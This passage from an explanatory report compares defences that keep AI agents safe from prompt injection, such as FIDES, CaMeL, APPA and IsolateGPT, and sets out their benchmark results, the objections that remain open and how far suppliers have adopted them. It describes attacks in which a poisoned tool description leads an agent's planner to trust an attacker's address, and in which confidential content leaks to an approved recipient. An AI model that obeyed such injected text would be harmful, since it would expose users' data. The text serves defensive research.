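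In a test with 20 multi-step company tasks, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and none of the attacks succeeded. Agents with permissive policies completed slightly more, 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. One model's completion rate with APPA fell to 56.5% without the branches and to 35.0% without the suggestions. On a second benchmark, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, again with no successful attacks.

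APPA also did much better than two FIDES-based setups on the company tasks, but the policies in those setups left out several rules that the tasks tested. The difference therefore reflects the policies more than FIDES itself. The 1,320 protected runs reused 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because leading models now resist its standard attacks without any added defence. Enforced separation adds little against those attacks but matters more against ones that still succeed, because its policy checks don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

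### Which objections still hold

The early designs lost a lot of usefulness, but later results largely answer this objection for tasks that an agent can plan in advance or complete using short answers from untrusted material. The objection still holds when the user wants the agent to follow instructions from outside sources. How often this matters depends on the work. In AgentDojo, the agent must choose its next step based on data it has read in only 5% of office tasks, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks.

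Restrictive labels can also spread until the agent can do almost nothing, as the blocked lunch invitation shows. Variables and branches limit this spread well when a short answer is enough, but less well for free text. An APPA branch could report the restaurant's opening day, but the name "Copper Pot" fits none of its fixed formats and would have to come back as untrusted text. A fixed format also guarantees only the form of an answer, so a misled branch can still report the wrong day.

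Someone also has to write the policies and label the data. FIDES's developers used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although people may have shared it more widely. APPA lets developers start with unlabelled tools and checks a tool only when a sensitive action depends on it. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) automatically generated permission lists for MCP servers from the servers' code. They sent 96 lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Automation reduces the work, but these lists cover only which files and networks a server needs, and someone still has to decide whether Priya's diet may go to a search company.

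FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA all assume that tool descriptions are honest. A planner that followed the rule about email in the description of Invariant Labs' adding tool would probably write the attacker's address into its plan, and the system would then treat that address as trusted. IsolateGPT treats apps as potentially hostile, so combining it with labels could cover both kinds of attack.

The hardest case is sensitive content that goes to an approved recipient as part of an ordinary message. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested systems that check whether each tool call has permission. In such systems, an agent that may read a confidential note and write to a certain destination can copy the note into a message without breaking either rule. Liu instead gives the agent a reference to the note, which it can pass to an approved tool but can't open. This blocked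 every leak of that kind in the tests, but it works only if the agent hasn't seen the text some other way.

Labels help when the recipient isn't allowed to read the note, unless the policy makes an exception for trusted requests. They don't solve the invoice problem, in which an auditor may receive totals but not the raw rows. The totals inherit the rows' label, so the system would block both files until someone wrote a rule allowing it to release sums. The system would then have to check how the agent made the file, as the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger does. The same objection applies to any system that checks only who receives the data.

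### What users would see

IsolateGPT's users would see a permission prompt when one app requested something from another, and could choose how long the permission lasted. PRUDENTIA's users would decide whether to approve an action or vouch for a piece of text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work but suggest showing the labels and where the data came from. A similar idea, the ledger, has already been tested with people, but the published evaluations of IsolateGPT, FIDES, PRUDENTIA and APPA measured only how the systems performed.

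Michael and Roesner report that CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policy to every user. They also found that none of the 21 proposals they reviewed fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Giving users more control would mean asking them harder questions. Deciding whether an agent can read a user's mailbox is easier than deciding whether text from people outside the user's company may influence which files the agent opens.

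The boundaries may also differ from the ones people imagine. Only IsolateGPT puts its boundaries between apps. In a label system, data from the calendar and the notes can mix freely if the user trusts both, while two emails in the same mailbox may have different labels. A settings page with one button per connector would still mislead users about where the boundaries are, although the mistake would be less dangerous.

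### Use by suppliers

By July 2026, Microsoft had documented FIDES's methods in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In their comparison, Kravchenko and colleagues used the toolkit's label tracking, automatic hiding of untrusted data and separate reading model. IsolateGPT's code is public, and its developers worked with LlamaIndex to make it available in the LlamaIndex toolkit.

Developers can build agents with these protections, but the assistants people use may not have them. The products that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed in April 2026 had no trust labels. No published evidence shows that a major consumer assistant has since adopted any of these designs in full, though companies don't always disclose how their products work internally.
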